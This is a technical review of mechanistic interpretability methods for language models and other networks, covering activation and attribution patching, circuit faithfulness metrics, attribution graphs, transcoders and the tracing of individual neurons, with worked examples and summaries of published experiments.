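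Patching a component's clean value into a corrupted run, often called denoising, tests whether that value is enough to restore the behaviour. Noising does the reverse, patching a corrupted value into a clean run to test whether the behaviour depends on that component's clean value. The two tests can give different results, as the redundancy example below shows.

Patching also reveals only what differs between the two prompts. Both of Nanda's prompts require the model to recognise that a name comes next, so a component that does only this has much the same activation in both runs, and patching it has little effect. The choice of the second input therefore limits which causes of a neuron's activation researchers can find by patching.

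### Faithfulness, completeness and the transfer test

Interventions can also test a whole circuit at once. Hanna and colleagues run the model on a clean input but give each node $v$ the following input:

$$\sum_{e=(u,v)} \big( i_e z_u + (1 - i_e) z'_u \big)$$

Here $i_e$ is 1 if the edge from $u$ to $v$ belongs to the circuit and 0 otherwise, $z_u$ is the output of $u$ in the current run, and $z'_u$ is its output on the corrupted input. Circuit edges carry the current run's values, and all other edges carry corrupted ones. If the measured quantity is $m$ under this intervention, $b$ for the full model on the clean input and $b'$ for the full model on the corrupted input, the circuit's faithfulness is

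$$F(C) = \frac{m - b'}{b - b'}$$

A score of 1 means that the circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour, and 0 means that it does no better than the full model does on the corrupted input.

For a hidden neuron, $m$, $b$ and $b'$ are its activations, so the formula works only with two inputs on which the neuron's activation differs. Inputs A and B can't serve as each other's baseline, because the target's activation is 2.5 on both and the denominator would be zero. With a baseline of zero for all three inputs, the circuit {$u_1$} has a faithfulness of 0.8 on A, and {$u_1$, $u_2$} has 1.2. The second score is above 1 because the circuit leaves out $u_3$, which lowers the target's activation.

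Whether a score above 1 is good depends on the purpose. *MIB* (2025), the paper behind the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, defines two summaries of faithfulness over all circuit sizes, where $k$ is the proportion of edges in the circuit:

$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 F(C_k)\, dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - F(C_k)|\, dk$$

Leaving out $u_3$ improves the circuit performance ratio (CPR), where higher is better, but worsens the circuit-model distance (CMD), where 0 is best. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) suggests using CPR to find components that help a model do well, and CMD to explain everything the model does. CMD therefore suits attributing an activation, because the components that lowered the activation are part of the explanation.

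Completeness asks whether a circuit has left out anything that matters. One version, which Arora and colleagues used, ablates the circuit itself and checks that little of the behaviour survives. If $M$ is the full model, this means $F(M \setminus C) \approx 0$. Hanna and colleagues describe a stricter test from the original study of GPT-2's circuit for the John-and-Mary task. It ablates the same components $K$ in both the circuit and the model, and requires the two to stay alike:

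$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)| \approx 0 \quad \text{for every } K \subseteq C$$

Testing every $K$ is possible only for the smallest circuits, and Hanna and colleagues point out that it is unclear how to choose a sensible sample.

A transfer test takes a circuit $C_1$ found on one set of inputs and measures its faithfulness on a different set. Hanna and colleagues divide the result by the faithfulness of the circuit $C_2$ found on that second set:

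$$T_{1 \to 2} = \frac{F_2(C_1)}{F_2(C_2)}$$

They reason that if a model handles both sets with the same mechanism, each circuit should work on the other's inputs. The score can change depending on which circuit is tested on the other's inputs, whereas the overlap between two circuits is the same in both directions. A large circuit also tends to score higher because it is more likely to contain the components required for the second set.

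### Attribution patching

Patching requires a new run of the model for every component on every input. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) calculate in *AtP* that a prompt of 1,024 tokens produces 2.7 billion neuron activations in a model with 70 billion parameters. Attribution patching uses two forward passes and one backward pass to estimate the effect of patching each of these activations.

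Let $T(a)$ be the target's value when a component's activation is $a$ and the network recomputes everything downstream. Patching changes $a$ to $a'$. The Taylor expansion of the result is

$$T(a') = T(a) + (a' - a)\frac{\partial T}{\partial a} + \tfrac{1}{2}(a' - a)^2 \frac{\partial^2 T}{\partial a^2} + \dots$$

Dropping everything after the first derivative gives

$$T(a') - T(a) \approx (a' - a) \frac{\partial T}{\partial a}$$

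The two forward passes supply $a$ and $a'$ for every component, and the backward pass supplies every derivative. Nanda estimates that this makes patching every head at every position about 30,000 times faster for GPT-2 XL on a prompt of 100 tokens.

If $a' = 0$, the estimate is $-a \cdot \partial T / \partial a$, so gradient times activation with the sign reversed is a linear estimate of the effect of zero ablation.

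In the running example, the derivative of the target with respect to $u_1$ on A is 1. Attribution patching therefore predicts that changing $u_1$ from 1.5 to 1 lowers the target by 0.5 and that changing it to 2 raises the target by 0.5. Both predictions are exact. It underestimates only the effect of zero ablation, because $u_3$ stops falling once $u_1$ drops below 1.

### Scoring edges: EAP and EAP-IG

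Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied this approximation to edges and called it edge attribution patching (EAP). In the notation of Hanna and colleagues, the score of the edge from $u$ to $v$ is

$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top \nabla_v L$$

where $L$ is the measured quantity and $\nabla_v L$ is its gradient with respect to the input of $v$. This works because the input of $v$ is a sum, so a change in one of its terms changes the sum by the same amount. One gradient serves every edge into $v$, which matters because GPT-2 Small has 32,491 edges even when each head and each MLP layer counts as a single node. The score covers only what $u$ sends to $v$ directly, but it follows the influence from $v$ onwards by every route. If $v$ is the target neuron itself, the score estimates a direct effect.

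EAP fails when the gradient is zero. Syed and colleagues note that this always happens with KL divergence, a measure of how far the patched model's predictions are from the original ones. Before any patch, the divergence is zero, its lowest possible value, so its gradient is zero too.

Hanna and colleagues built EAP-IG to avoid the problem. It averages the gradient over blends of the corrupted and clean inputs' embeddings, and multiplies the average by the edge's total change:

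$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\big(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z - z')\big)$$

In the gradient term, $z$ and $z'$ are the clean and corrupted embeddings. Hanna and colleagues used $m = 5$. This method is the edge counterpart of IG-inputs, so its scores also need not add up to the total change.

"Have Faith in Faithfulness" compares EAP, EAP-IG and activation patching on six tasks in GPT-2 Small, measuring the output each time. For subject–verb agreement, EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges. EAP ranked the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP layer too low, and many of the heads it selected had no incoming edges, which cut them off from the input. EAP-IG avoided both problems. On indirect object identification, circuits from activation patching exceeded a faithfulness of 0.8, while both gradient methods levelled off around 0.6 when they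 used the logit difference.

Real patching didn't always give the best circuits, though. When the task was to name a word's category, EAP-IG with KL divergence found a fully faithful circuit of 2,000 edges, and the circuits built from real patching scores did worse. Knowing each edge's exact individual effect is evidently not enough to choose a good set of edges.

### The two failures that AtP\* repairs

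Kramár and colleagues looked for important components that attribution patching ranks far too low. They found two common causes and corrected both in a method called AtP\*.

One cause is saturated attention. As the key at one position varies, a head's attention to that position follows a sigmoid curve. If the input to the sigmoid is 6, the attention weight is 0.998. If patching changes the input to −6, the weight falls to 0.002, a drop of almost 1. Attribution patching predicts a drop of only 0.03 because the slope at 6 is so small. AtP\* computes the new attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for what comes after them. This also gives queries and keys their own attribution scores. RelP does not score them because it holds the attention weights fixed.

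The other cause is cancellation. Suppose a component has a direct effect of +10 and an indirect effect of −9, for a total of +1. If the linear approximation overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, giving −9.9, the estimated total is 0.1, a tenth of the true value. AtP\* repeats the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. When it blocks the layer that carries the indirect effect, the estimate is the direct effect of 10. The average no longer estimates the real effect, but it flags the component for real patching.

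In tests on Pythia language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, attribution patching needed fewer runs than the alternatives to find and verify the components with the largest effects, and the corrections helped further. The cancellation fix helped less when Kramár and colleagues averaged over many prompts, because cancellation tends to depend on the particular prompt. Such averaging isn't possible when explaining one activation on one input, so the fix matters more there.

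### How good the approximation is

Syed and colleagues checked their approximation, edge attribution patching (EAP), on a small model that completes Python documentation strings (the Docstring task). Attribution scores explained only 27% of the variance in the real patching effects ($R^2 = 0.27$). The best-fitting line had a slope of 0.531, and they concluded that attribution patching makes effects look about twice as large as they are. The slope is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because an $R^2$ of 0.27 is a correlation of about 0.52, and in an ordinary least-squares fit, two sets of scores with equal spread and that correlation would also give a slope of 0.52. They did find overestimates for the outlying edges they examined individually, where the effect levelled off as the patch grew. Despite the weak correlation, EAP recovered previously published circuits better than ACDC, a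 method that uses real patching, on two of three tasks.

Later tests show that the accuracy of attribution patching depends heavily on the model and the task. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared it with real patching on 14 combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest real effects, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the range of real effects, depending on the combination. The errors were 42% or more on all five factual-recall tasks and 15% to 22% on the five versions of the John-and-Mary task. In GPT-2 Small, one head ranked 7th by its real effect and 27th by attribution patching.

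Most of the error in the first-order estimate was traced to curvature in the rest of the network rather than to the nonlinearity at the component itself. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times the local curvature and almost uncorrelated with it. The proposed correction adds the second-order term of the Taylor expansion, in small steps if the patch is large. For GPT-2 on the John-and-Mary task, five steps reduced the error from 18% to 3%. For factual recall in Llama 3.1 8B, the error fell only from 53% to 49%, so most of it comes from something other than the second-order term.

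*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions? (2026)* tested two models that control robots from images and written instructions. Attribution and activation patching had a correlation of 0.946 in one model and 0.089 in the other, where the correlation was not statistically significant. A user could not have predicted from the method itself which result they would get.

In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found that four components accounted for 80% of attribution patching's error in an example on GPT-2, and that a component's error tends to recur across prompts for the same task. By measuring real effects on a few prompts, they cut the error in components' average effects on factual completion by 75% to 79%. Averaging over prompts doesn't remove these recurring errors, which can also make the attribution sets of two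 inputs more similar.

### An exhaustive test in a model of the fly's visual system

Usually nobody knows the real effect of every connection in a network. In *FlyHack*, Dhawan (2026) measured these effects in flyvis, a neural network whose wiring follows a map of the fruit fly's visual system (a connectome). Flyvis has about 45,000 neurons, but all connections from one cell type to another share a strength, which leaves 604 connection classes. Its developers trained 50 versions to estimate motion in video. For this part of the study, Dhawan ablated each class on its own in ten of them and recorded the change in the network's output, its motion estimate.

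Dhawan then compared the real effects of the ablations with the scores from integrated gradients and EAP. The ablations set each connection's current to either zero or its average on other videos, and the attribution scores used either a matching or a mismatched baseline. The table averages the results over two kinds of motion.

| Method | Baseline of the scores | Ablation | Rank correlation | Real top 20 found in the method's top 20 |
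|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | zero | zero | 0.70 | 9.5 |
| Integrated gradients | zero | mean | 0.06 | 8.8 |
| Integrated gradients | mean | mean | 0.48 | 10.1 |
| EAP | zero | zero | 0.89 | 10.0 |
| EAP | zero | mean | 0.13 | 9.7 |
| EAP | mean | mean | 0.87 | 13.1 |

EAP ranked the full set of 604 connections poorly with a mismatched baseline (correlation 0.13) and much better with a matched one (0.87). The choice of baseline mattered much less for finding the 20 most important connections, and even the best combination found only 13 of them.

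EAP probably did better than integrated gradients because the test matches how EAP works. Each ablation removed one connection and left the rest intact, and EAP takes its gradient in the intact network. Dhawan's version of integrated gradients scaled all 604 connections together, so it divided their joint effect among them.

The results don't support Dhawan's prediction that the methods would miss inhibitory connections (those that suppress the receiving cell) especially often. Pooled over models and kinds of motion, there were 400 top connections. With matched mean baselines, integrated gradients left 127 of them outside its own top 40, and EAP left out 72. Inhibitory connections made up 44% of the misses for integrated gradients and 50% for EAP, compared with 43% to 46% of the top connections overall.

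Dhawan also tested whether the top-ranked connections could preserve the full model's behaviour with all other connections set to zero. Behaviour counted as preserved if the reduced model reproduced the full model's response to at least six of eight video clips. Meeting this threshold took a median of 320 of the 604 connections, even when Dhawan ranked them by their real individual effects.

When ablated connections carried their average current on the same clip, those averages still contained information about the clip. In 16 of 20 cases, a search using this kind of ablation found much smaller circuits that seemed to work, with a median of 4.5 connections. In 13 of those 16, no path led from the light-sensing cells to the part that reads out motion, so the readout was relying on information from the ablated connections.

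For hidden neurons, Dhawan searched for small sets of cell types that preserved the tuning of the T4 and T5 cells, which respond to motion in particular directions. The search succeeded in 25 of the 50 versions of the network. One cell type appeared in all 25 sets, but the others varied. Networks with the same wiring plan and training task can therefore need different components to drive the same neurons.

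### Redundant causes

Ablating one component at a time can miss a cause. Suppose a target is $t = \min(1, u_1 + u_2)$, with $u_1 = u_2 = 1$. Either input alone is enough to bring $t$ to 1, as in a logical OR, so setting one of them to zero leaves $t$ unchanged. The target $t = \max(0, u_1 + u_2 - 1)$ also equals 1 when $u_1 = u_2 = 1$, but it needs both inputs, as in a logical AND.

| Test | OR: $\min(1, u_1 + u_2)$ | AND: $\max(0, u_1 + u_2 - 1)$ |
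|---|---|---|
| Remove $u_1$ only | 0 | −1 |
| Remove both | −1 | −1 |
| Start with both removed, restore $u_1$ | +1 | 0 |
| Gradient times activation for $u_1$ | 0 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients for $u_1$ | ½ | ½ |

In the OR case, removing either input alone does not change $t$, but removing both lowers it by 1. Gradient times activation correctly predicts that removing one input has no effect, so it leaves both causes out of the attribution set. Integrated gradients gives each input half the credit, which is reasonable, but it gives the same scores in the AND case. To distinguish the two cases, one must remove or restore the inputs in different combinations, which shows that either input is sufficient in the OR case and both are necessary in the AND case.

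Redundancy also shows why circuits need a completeness test. In the OR case, the circuit {$u_1$} has a faithfulness of 1 with a baseline of zero. Ablating that circuit leaves $t$ at 1, because $u_2$ alone is enough to activate it.

Checking combinations quickly becomes expensive. For the 604 connection classes in flyvis there are 182,106 pairs, and redundancy can involve more than two components.

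### Self-repair in language models

Language models often compensate when a component is ablated. McGrath and colleagues named this compensation between layers the Hydra effect. They observed it even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly disables units during training and might otherwise have explained the effect. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found self-repair after ablating single attention heads in several model families, using ordinary training text. The repair was usually partial, but it varied greatly between prompts and sometimes more than made up for the loss. They attributed part of it to the final normalisation step and part to small groups of neurons that counteract the head.

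Ahmad and colleagues argue that compensation can occur without a backup switching on. If a later neuron always subtracts part of what an earlier one contributes, ablating the earlier neuron also removes the subtraction, so the total falls by less than expected. In the running example, $u_3$ offsets $u_1$ in this way on input A.

Ahmad and colleagues varied the size of the intervention to tell counterweights from backups. A backup would stay at its normal level until the signal was weak enough and then start to respond, while a counterweight would respond in proportion throughout. In each of four language models judging whether statements were true, one or two neurons accounted for a little over half of the judgement. As the researchers weakened and then reversed the signal from those neurons, the contributions of 68 of 81 later components changed reliably and roughly linearly, and 52 of the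 68 were counterweights. In Gemma-2-9B, one neuron's contribution went from −2.1 in the intact model to +3.9 when they fully reversed the signal.

The evidence is good for this task, but the 81 components all had weights that promote or suppress words for true and false, so the proportion of counterweights may differ elsewhere. Attribution patching can estimate the total effect correctly when a counterweight is proportional, because the gradient in the intact network already includes it, but it can't detect a backup that switches on only after a large change.

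### The same patching result from different mechanisms

Intervening on a component captures the effects of every nonlinearity and every downstream response to the change, which a gradient score can only approximate. If patching a component changes the target neuron's activation, the component's original value mattered for that input, relative to the replacement value. If the activation doesn't change, the component may be irrelevant or redundant.

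Even a clear effect doesn't establish what the network computed. In the John-and-Mary example, patching shows that information about the second subject moves to the last position around layers 7 and 8. Nanda knew from other work that earlier heads detect that the name is a repeat, and that this is the information that moves. But his patching result is also consistent with another mechanism he describes, in which the heads move the name itself and later layers copy any earlier name that doesn't match it.

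## Tracing a neuron back through many layers

To find out what drove a target neuron's immediate sources, researchers treat each important source as a new target and repeat the attribution until they reach the input tokens. This produces an attribution graph for one input, in which nodes are components and edges are weighted by the attribution scores between them.

### Building the graph

The simplest procedure has four steps:

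1. Choose a target, such as a neuron at one token position.
2. Score the direct effect of every upstream component on the target.
3. Drop the components whose scores fall below a threshold.
4. Make each remaining component a target and repeat, until only input tokens are left.

The edges carry direct effects, because total effects would count the same influence on more than one edge.

Dropping weak edges one at a time can remove an important source. Suppose ten neurons each supply 10% of the target's value, and a single earlier neuron supplies 40% of each of their values. Each edge from the earlier neuron carries only 4% of the target's value, so a rule that cuts every edge below 5% removes that neuron from the graph, even though it accounts for 40% of the target's value.

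Researchers therefore usually prune by each component's influence on the final target. Arora and colleagues score every neuron against the final target in one backward pass, keep those above a threshold, and only then compute the edges between the survivors. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, compute the edges first and then add up influence over all paths. They take the absolute values of the edges into each node and rescale them to sum to 1. If the matrix $A$ holds the results, the influence of every node on every other is

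$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

The entries of $A$ cover single edges, those of $A^2$ cover paths with two edges, and so on.

In the running example, the direct contributions on input A are 3 from $u_1$, 1 from $u_2$ and −0.5 from $u_3$, and $u_1$ is the only source of $u_3$. Ignoring the biases, the rescaled edges into the target are 0.67, 0.22 and 0.11. The influence of $u_1$ is 0.67 directly plus 0.11 through $u_3$, or 0.78. The route through $u_3$ lowers the target, but taking absolute values counts it as extra influence. This influence score is sensible for deciding what to keep in a graph, but it doesn't measure how much a component raised the target.

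Pruning is necessary because even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues typically remove 90% of the nodes and lose about 20% of the behaviour that the graph explains. For one prompt about an acronym, a lenient threshold left 236 nodes, which accounted for 87% of the inputs to the important nodes. Their default threshold left 55 nodes, which accounted for 70%, and a stricter one left 27, which accounted for 58%. The number of components that two inputs appear to share therefore depends partly on the pruning threshold.

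### Too many paths, and paths that cancel

A graph gives totals for nodes and edges, but a neuron's effect may be the sum of a vast number of paths. Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons in each layer. At each layer, a path from a token's embedding to a neuron with 20 layers beneath it can pass through one neuron or skip the layer. This gives about $10^{83}$ paths at a single token position, not counting those through attention heads.

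Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, score individual paths. If a path runs through units with activations $a_0, a_1, \dots, a_L$, from an input to the target, its contribution is

$$C = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial a_L}{\partial a_{L-1}} \cdots \frac{\partial a_1}{\partial a_0} \cdot \frac{d a_0}{d \alpha} \, d\alpha$$

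As in integrated gradients, $\alpha$ moves the whole input from the baseline to its actual value. Each derivative covers only the connection between two neighbouring units on the path.

The running example has three paths if $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the inputs. As both inputs rise from zero to their values on A, the target's ReLU switches on a quarter of the way along, and $u_3$ switches on two thirds of the way along.

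| Path | Product of the weights | Change in the input | Part of the way that counts | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $u_1$ → target | 2 | 1.5 | 3/4 | 2.25 |
| $u_1$ → $u_3$ → target | −1 | 1.5 | 1/3 | −0.5 |
| $u_2$ → target | 1 | 1 | 3/4 | 0.75 |

The contributions add up to the target's activation of 2.5. Those of the two paths from $u_1$ add up to 1.75, the integrated-gradients score of $u_1$, and that of the path through $u_3$ equals the conductance of $u_3$. In general, the contributions of all paths through a neuron add up to its conductance, and the contributions of all paths across any complete cut of the network add up to the target's change from the baseline.

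Liu and colleagues acknowledge that earlier work defined the same quantity for a single path. They add a guarantee that the sums agree at every level of detail, and a way to find the strongest paths without listing all of them. Their search groups paths that begin with the same units and calculates an upper limit on the strength of the paths in each group. It always extends the group with the highest limit. Once a complete path is stronger than every remaining limit, no undiscovered path can be stronger. The search worked on a laptop for a network with 12 layers of 128 neurons, which has about $10^{28}$ paths, and its running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of paths requested.

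One study used path contributions to examine a neuron that is highly active on images of a handwritten 3 but contributes little to the logit for "3". The neuron is in the first of three hidden layers, so it has 128 × 128 = 16,384 paths to each logit. Its contribution to "3" was small because strong positive and negative paths cancelled out, not because all the paths were weak. The positive and negative totals for "3" were about as large as those for "9", where the neuron's net effect is strongly positive, and "8", where it is strongly negative. Scores for whole neurons in the next layer hid much of this cancellation because it had already happened within each score.

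That experiment followed a neuron's effects forwards to the output, but the same sums apply to the paths leading into a hidden neuron. Two inputs could give a neuron the same net scores even if large opposing paths are active on only one of them. It is less clear how useful the method would be for a language model, since Liu and colleagues applied it to image classifiers and a model of the mouse retina, and the strongest thousand paths out of $10^{83}$ might account for very little of the total.

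### Learned features as the units

A path may also lead back to a polysemantic neuron, in which case it doesn't show what kind of input drove the target. Many researchers therefore replace neurons with learned features, units trained to activate rarely, in the hope that each will do so for one recognisable reason.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns to rewrite a vector inside the model as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. A transcoder imitates an MLP layer, taking the layer's input and predicting its output through a wide set of features, few of which are active at once. Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

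$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{\ell} x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell} a^{\ell'}$$

Here $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a^{\ell}$ holds the activations of the features that take it as input, and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the predicted output of that layer's MLP. JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves larger ones unchanged. Training penalises prediction errors and the number and strength of active features.

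Ameisen and colleagues replaced every MLP in an 18-layer language model with their largest transcoder, which had 10 million features. The resulting model chose the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts, which excluded easy ones where the original was at least 80% confident. For tracing, they build a separate replacement model for each prompt. It holds the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values in the original model, as RelP does, and adds back the transcoder's error at each layer and position. It therefore reproduces the original's activations and output exactly on that prompt.

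Only the features' own thresholds remain nonlinear, so a target feature's value before its threshold is the sum of its incoming edges:

$$h_t = \sum_s a_s w_{s \to t}$$

The sources $s$ are earlier features, token embeddings and errors. The same sum works for a raw target neuron, because the neuron also reads from the residual stream. However, the trace omits the MLP neurons in between.

An error node represents what the transcoder failed to reproduce at one layer and position. It influences later nodes but has no incoming edges, so a trace that reaches it stops there. Ameisen and colleagues describe a model refusing a request for malware that the user had disguised with scrambled spelling. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so they couldn't trace the features involved in the refusal back to their source. Error nodes may be especially common on unusual inputs, which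 are often the ones where people most want to know what activated a neuron.

As with RelP, holding the attention patterns fixed hides why a head attended where it did. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt", the graph traces the prediction "Sally" to the earlier "Sally", but not to the "Aunt" before it, which is why the head attended there. Graphs also normally show only active features, so they miss cases where a feature's inactivity matters. For example, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that familiar names suppress. Explaining why the model answers a question may require explaining why those features were inactive.

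Cross-layer features make traces shorter. For one analogy prompt, the average path from token to output had 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 when each layer had its own transcoder. On a prompt that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and then gives Copenhagen, the separate transcoders produced a chain of seven "Copenhagen" features, which the cross-layer version merged into features at layer 1. But the merged graph no longer shows how Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthened each other from layer to layer, so it may be easier to read partly because it omits some of what the model did.

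To check the graphs, Ameisen and colleagues removed features from the original model and measured how other features changed. Influence in the graph predicted these changes fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.72. They also made the same changes to the original model and the replacement model. The effects pointed in similar directions one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew over further layers. This is a serious weakness for long traces, because predictions are least reliable for the most distant causes.

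### Weights that hold across inputs

An edge in an attribution graph holds for one input. The replacement model also contains weights that are the same on every input. The weight from feature $s$ to feature $t$ along the residual stream is

$$V_{st} = \Big\langle \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{s \to \ell},\; W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{t} \Big\rangle$$

$V_{st}$ measures how well everything that $s$ writes before layer $\ell_t$ matches what $t$ reads. On a given input, $s$ contributes $a_s V_{st}$ to $t$ along this route. The rest of the edge from $s$ to $t$ goes through attention heads and varies with the attention patterns.

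Fixed weights matter for comparing inputs because different sources can act on a target through the same set of weights. In the transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for numbers ending in 5 receive positive weights from one feature for adding digits 6 and 9 and another for adding 7 and 8. The sum 36 + 59 activates the 6-and-9 feature, and 37 + 58 would presumably activate the 7-and-8 feature. The attribution sets would then differ, but the same set of weights covers both sums, so it seems reasonable to call this one mechanism with two inputs.

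Unfortunately, most of these weights are hard to interpret. Millions of features share the residual stream, so nearly every pair has some weight between them, including pairs that are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues call this interference. They reduce it by multiplying each weight by the source's average activation, weighted by how active the target is:

$$V_{ij}^{\mathrm{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_j a_i]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]} V_{ij}$$

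Here $i$ is the source and $j$ is the target. A source with a weight of 10 that is never active alongside the target scores 0, and one with a weight of 1 and a weighted average activation of 3 scores 3. The score works poorly for suppression, because a feature that reliably suppresses the target is rarely active when the target is, so it scores near zero. Ameisen and colleagues also found that some tiny weights received high scores just because the two features often occur together.

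Restricting the features to one task worked better. Among features active on at least 10 of 10,000 two-number additions, most of the connections made sense. In a test of the separate routes on 36 + 59, reversing the features for the 6 disrupted the final digit but left the estimate of the total's size mostly intact, and the model answered 98 instead of 95.

### The case for raw neurons

Learned features take a lot of resources to train up front, and they add errors that the original model doesn't have. Arora and colleagues argue that researchers gave up on neurons too early, partly because many researchers had tested the wrong values. Earlier comparisons used the coordinates of the MLP output, the vector that the layer adds to the residual stream. Each coordinate mixes contributions from all the layer's neurons, whose own activations are computed one step earlier.

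On subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, circuits of neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than equally effective circuits of MLP output coordinates. With integrated gradients, the neuron circuits were somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features, but switching to RelP closed the gap. Tests on two Gemma 2 models gave similar results. All of these experiments traced the model's output.

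Arora and colleagues suggest that neurons do well because the nonlinearity acts on each one separately, which favours representing meaningful quantities in individual neurons. Nothing comparable favours individual coordinates of the output. The neurons' scores also varied more and had more extreme values, so fewer neurons were needed to reach the same total effect.

Ameisen and colleagues judged neurons less favourably. They set all neurons below a chosen activation to zero and compared the rest with transcoder features. The features were better on every measure, including reconstruction error, interpretability and the quality of the graphs. Arora and colleagues object that the simplest comparison would trace through all the neurons with the same gradient method. The objection seems right, since setting weak activations to zero damages the model before tracing begins. But their own experiments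 used SAEs, not cross-layer transcoders, so the results don't show that neurons would match the features in Anthropic's graphs.

Neurons can be hard to interpret. One neuron in layer 19 of Llama takes negative values on plural subjects in English and, less cleanly, positive values on plural forms of the verb "to be able to" in Spanish and Portuguese. The sign of its activation therefore matters as well as the size, and Arora and colleagues describe each neuron's positive and negative activations separately.

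Features can have the opposite problem of being too specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Features also became more specific as the transcoder grew. A larger transcoder can therefore make two attribution sets overlap less even though the model hasn't changed. Neurons don't have this problem because the model fixes their number. They are probably the safer units for comparing what activated a given neuron on different inputs, and features can help interpret the result.

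### The capital of the state containing Dallas

One example in the neuron basis shows how much of the tracing is automatic. Arora and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" and began its reply with "Answer:". A model can answer this by getting from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. Anthropic's researchers had already studied the same question in Claude 3.5 Haiku using learned features.

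They traced back from the output, using the sum of the five highest next-token logits as the target. They scored each neuron at each position with RelP, using a baseline of zero, and kept those that contributed at least 0.5% of the target. They also removed 12 neurons that had appeared at many positions in every dataset they traced. They used direct effects for the edges.

This left 257 neurons. The researchers read machine-written descriptions of what activates each one, picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, and sorted these into six groups. To test a group, they multiplied its activations by a number between −4 and 4 and looked at the model's top prediction.

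| Group | Neurons | Layers | Examples from the descriptions | Top prediction after steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 2 | 0, 5 | Houston; places in Texas | changed |
| State | 6 | 0–21 | statehood | did not change |
| Capital | 6 | 3–20 | Washington, D.C. | changed |
| Texas | 2 | 6, 21 | | changed to another state's capital |
| Say a capital | 4 | 17–23 | "capital" in all four | changed |
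| Say Austin | 3 | 30, 31 | words ending in "un" | changed |

Suppressing the Texas group gave the clearest result. The model still named a state capital, but for the wrong state, as expected if the group's two neurons help carry the intermediate answer. Arora and colleagues report that the changes for the other four groups also matched their supposed roles.

The State group shows that neurons with a high attribution score and a fitting description don't necessarily determine the model's output. Its six neurons may be redundant, or the model may not need a separate representation of "state" once it has identified Texas. Steering them might also have changed the probabilities without changing the top prediction.

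Arora and colleagues call it striking that the six groups match those from Anthropic's study of a different model. The match is less surprising because they already knew the earlier categories and chose 23 of 257 neurons based on the neurons' descriptions. The steering results are better evidence, although a multiplier as large as 4 or −4 can push neurons well outside their normal range.

One neuron from the "say a capital" group also affected the answers to similar questions. Arora and colleagues varied its activation between zero and twice its normal value across 50 such questions, and in most cases this was enough to switch the top answer from the capital to the state. A trace of learned features on nearly the same prompt fits this result. Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream*, a guide to an online tool for such traces, describes how suppressing the "capital" step made the model answer "Texas".

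### How far back the causes lie

Researchers often describe a neuron by looking at texts that strongly activate it, especially the words just before the activation. In *ADAG*, Arora and colleagues tested whether those words are enough to describe the neuron. They chose 128 neurons at random from each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and found each neuron's 20 most positive and 20 most negative activations in the first 128 tokens of 1,000 web documents. They then attributed each activation to the input tokens, again leaving out the special opening token.

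The eight preceding tokens explained the neurons' activations well only in the first three layers. In later layers, a growing share of the attribution went to tokens further back. Passages that look alike near an activation may therefore have activated the neuron for different reasons. An important word much earlier in the text may also be what connects passages that look different near the activation.

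Because RelP gives no credit for influencing where the heads attended, the measurement doesn't give a full account of which distant words mattered.

### Finding the head that carried the signal

Only attention heads move information between positions, so any influence from an earlier token has to pass through at least one. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) identifies which head each neuron's influence passes through. It studies subject–verb agreement in Pythia-1B, a language model with 16 layers of 8 heads each, using sentence beginnings such as "The key to the cabinet". The model has to move the grammatical number of "key" to the last position, where it predicts "is" or "are".

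For a neuron before the last position, they proceeded as follows:

1. Change the neuron's activation and measure the effect downstream.
2. Make the same change again, but hold what a chosen head copies from that position at its original value.
3. Credit the head with whatever part of the effect has disappeared.

For example, if the change has an effect of 1 and only 0.3 remains when the head's copied value stays fixed, 0.7 of the effect went through that head. Yao and colleagues looked at which head's interventions affected neurons at the last position. The same approach would work for a hidden neuron, with its activation as the measured effect.

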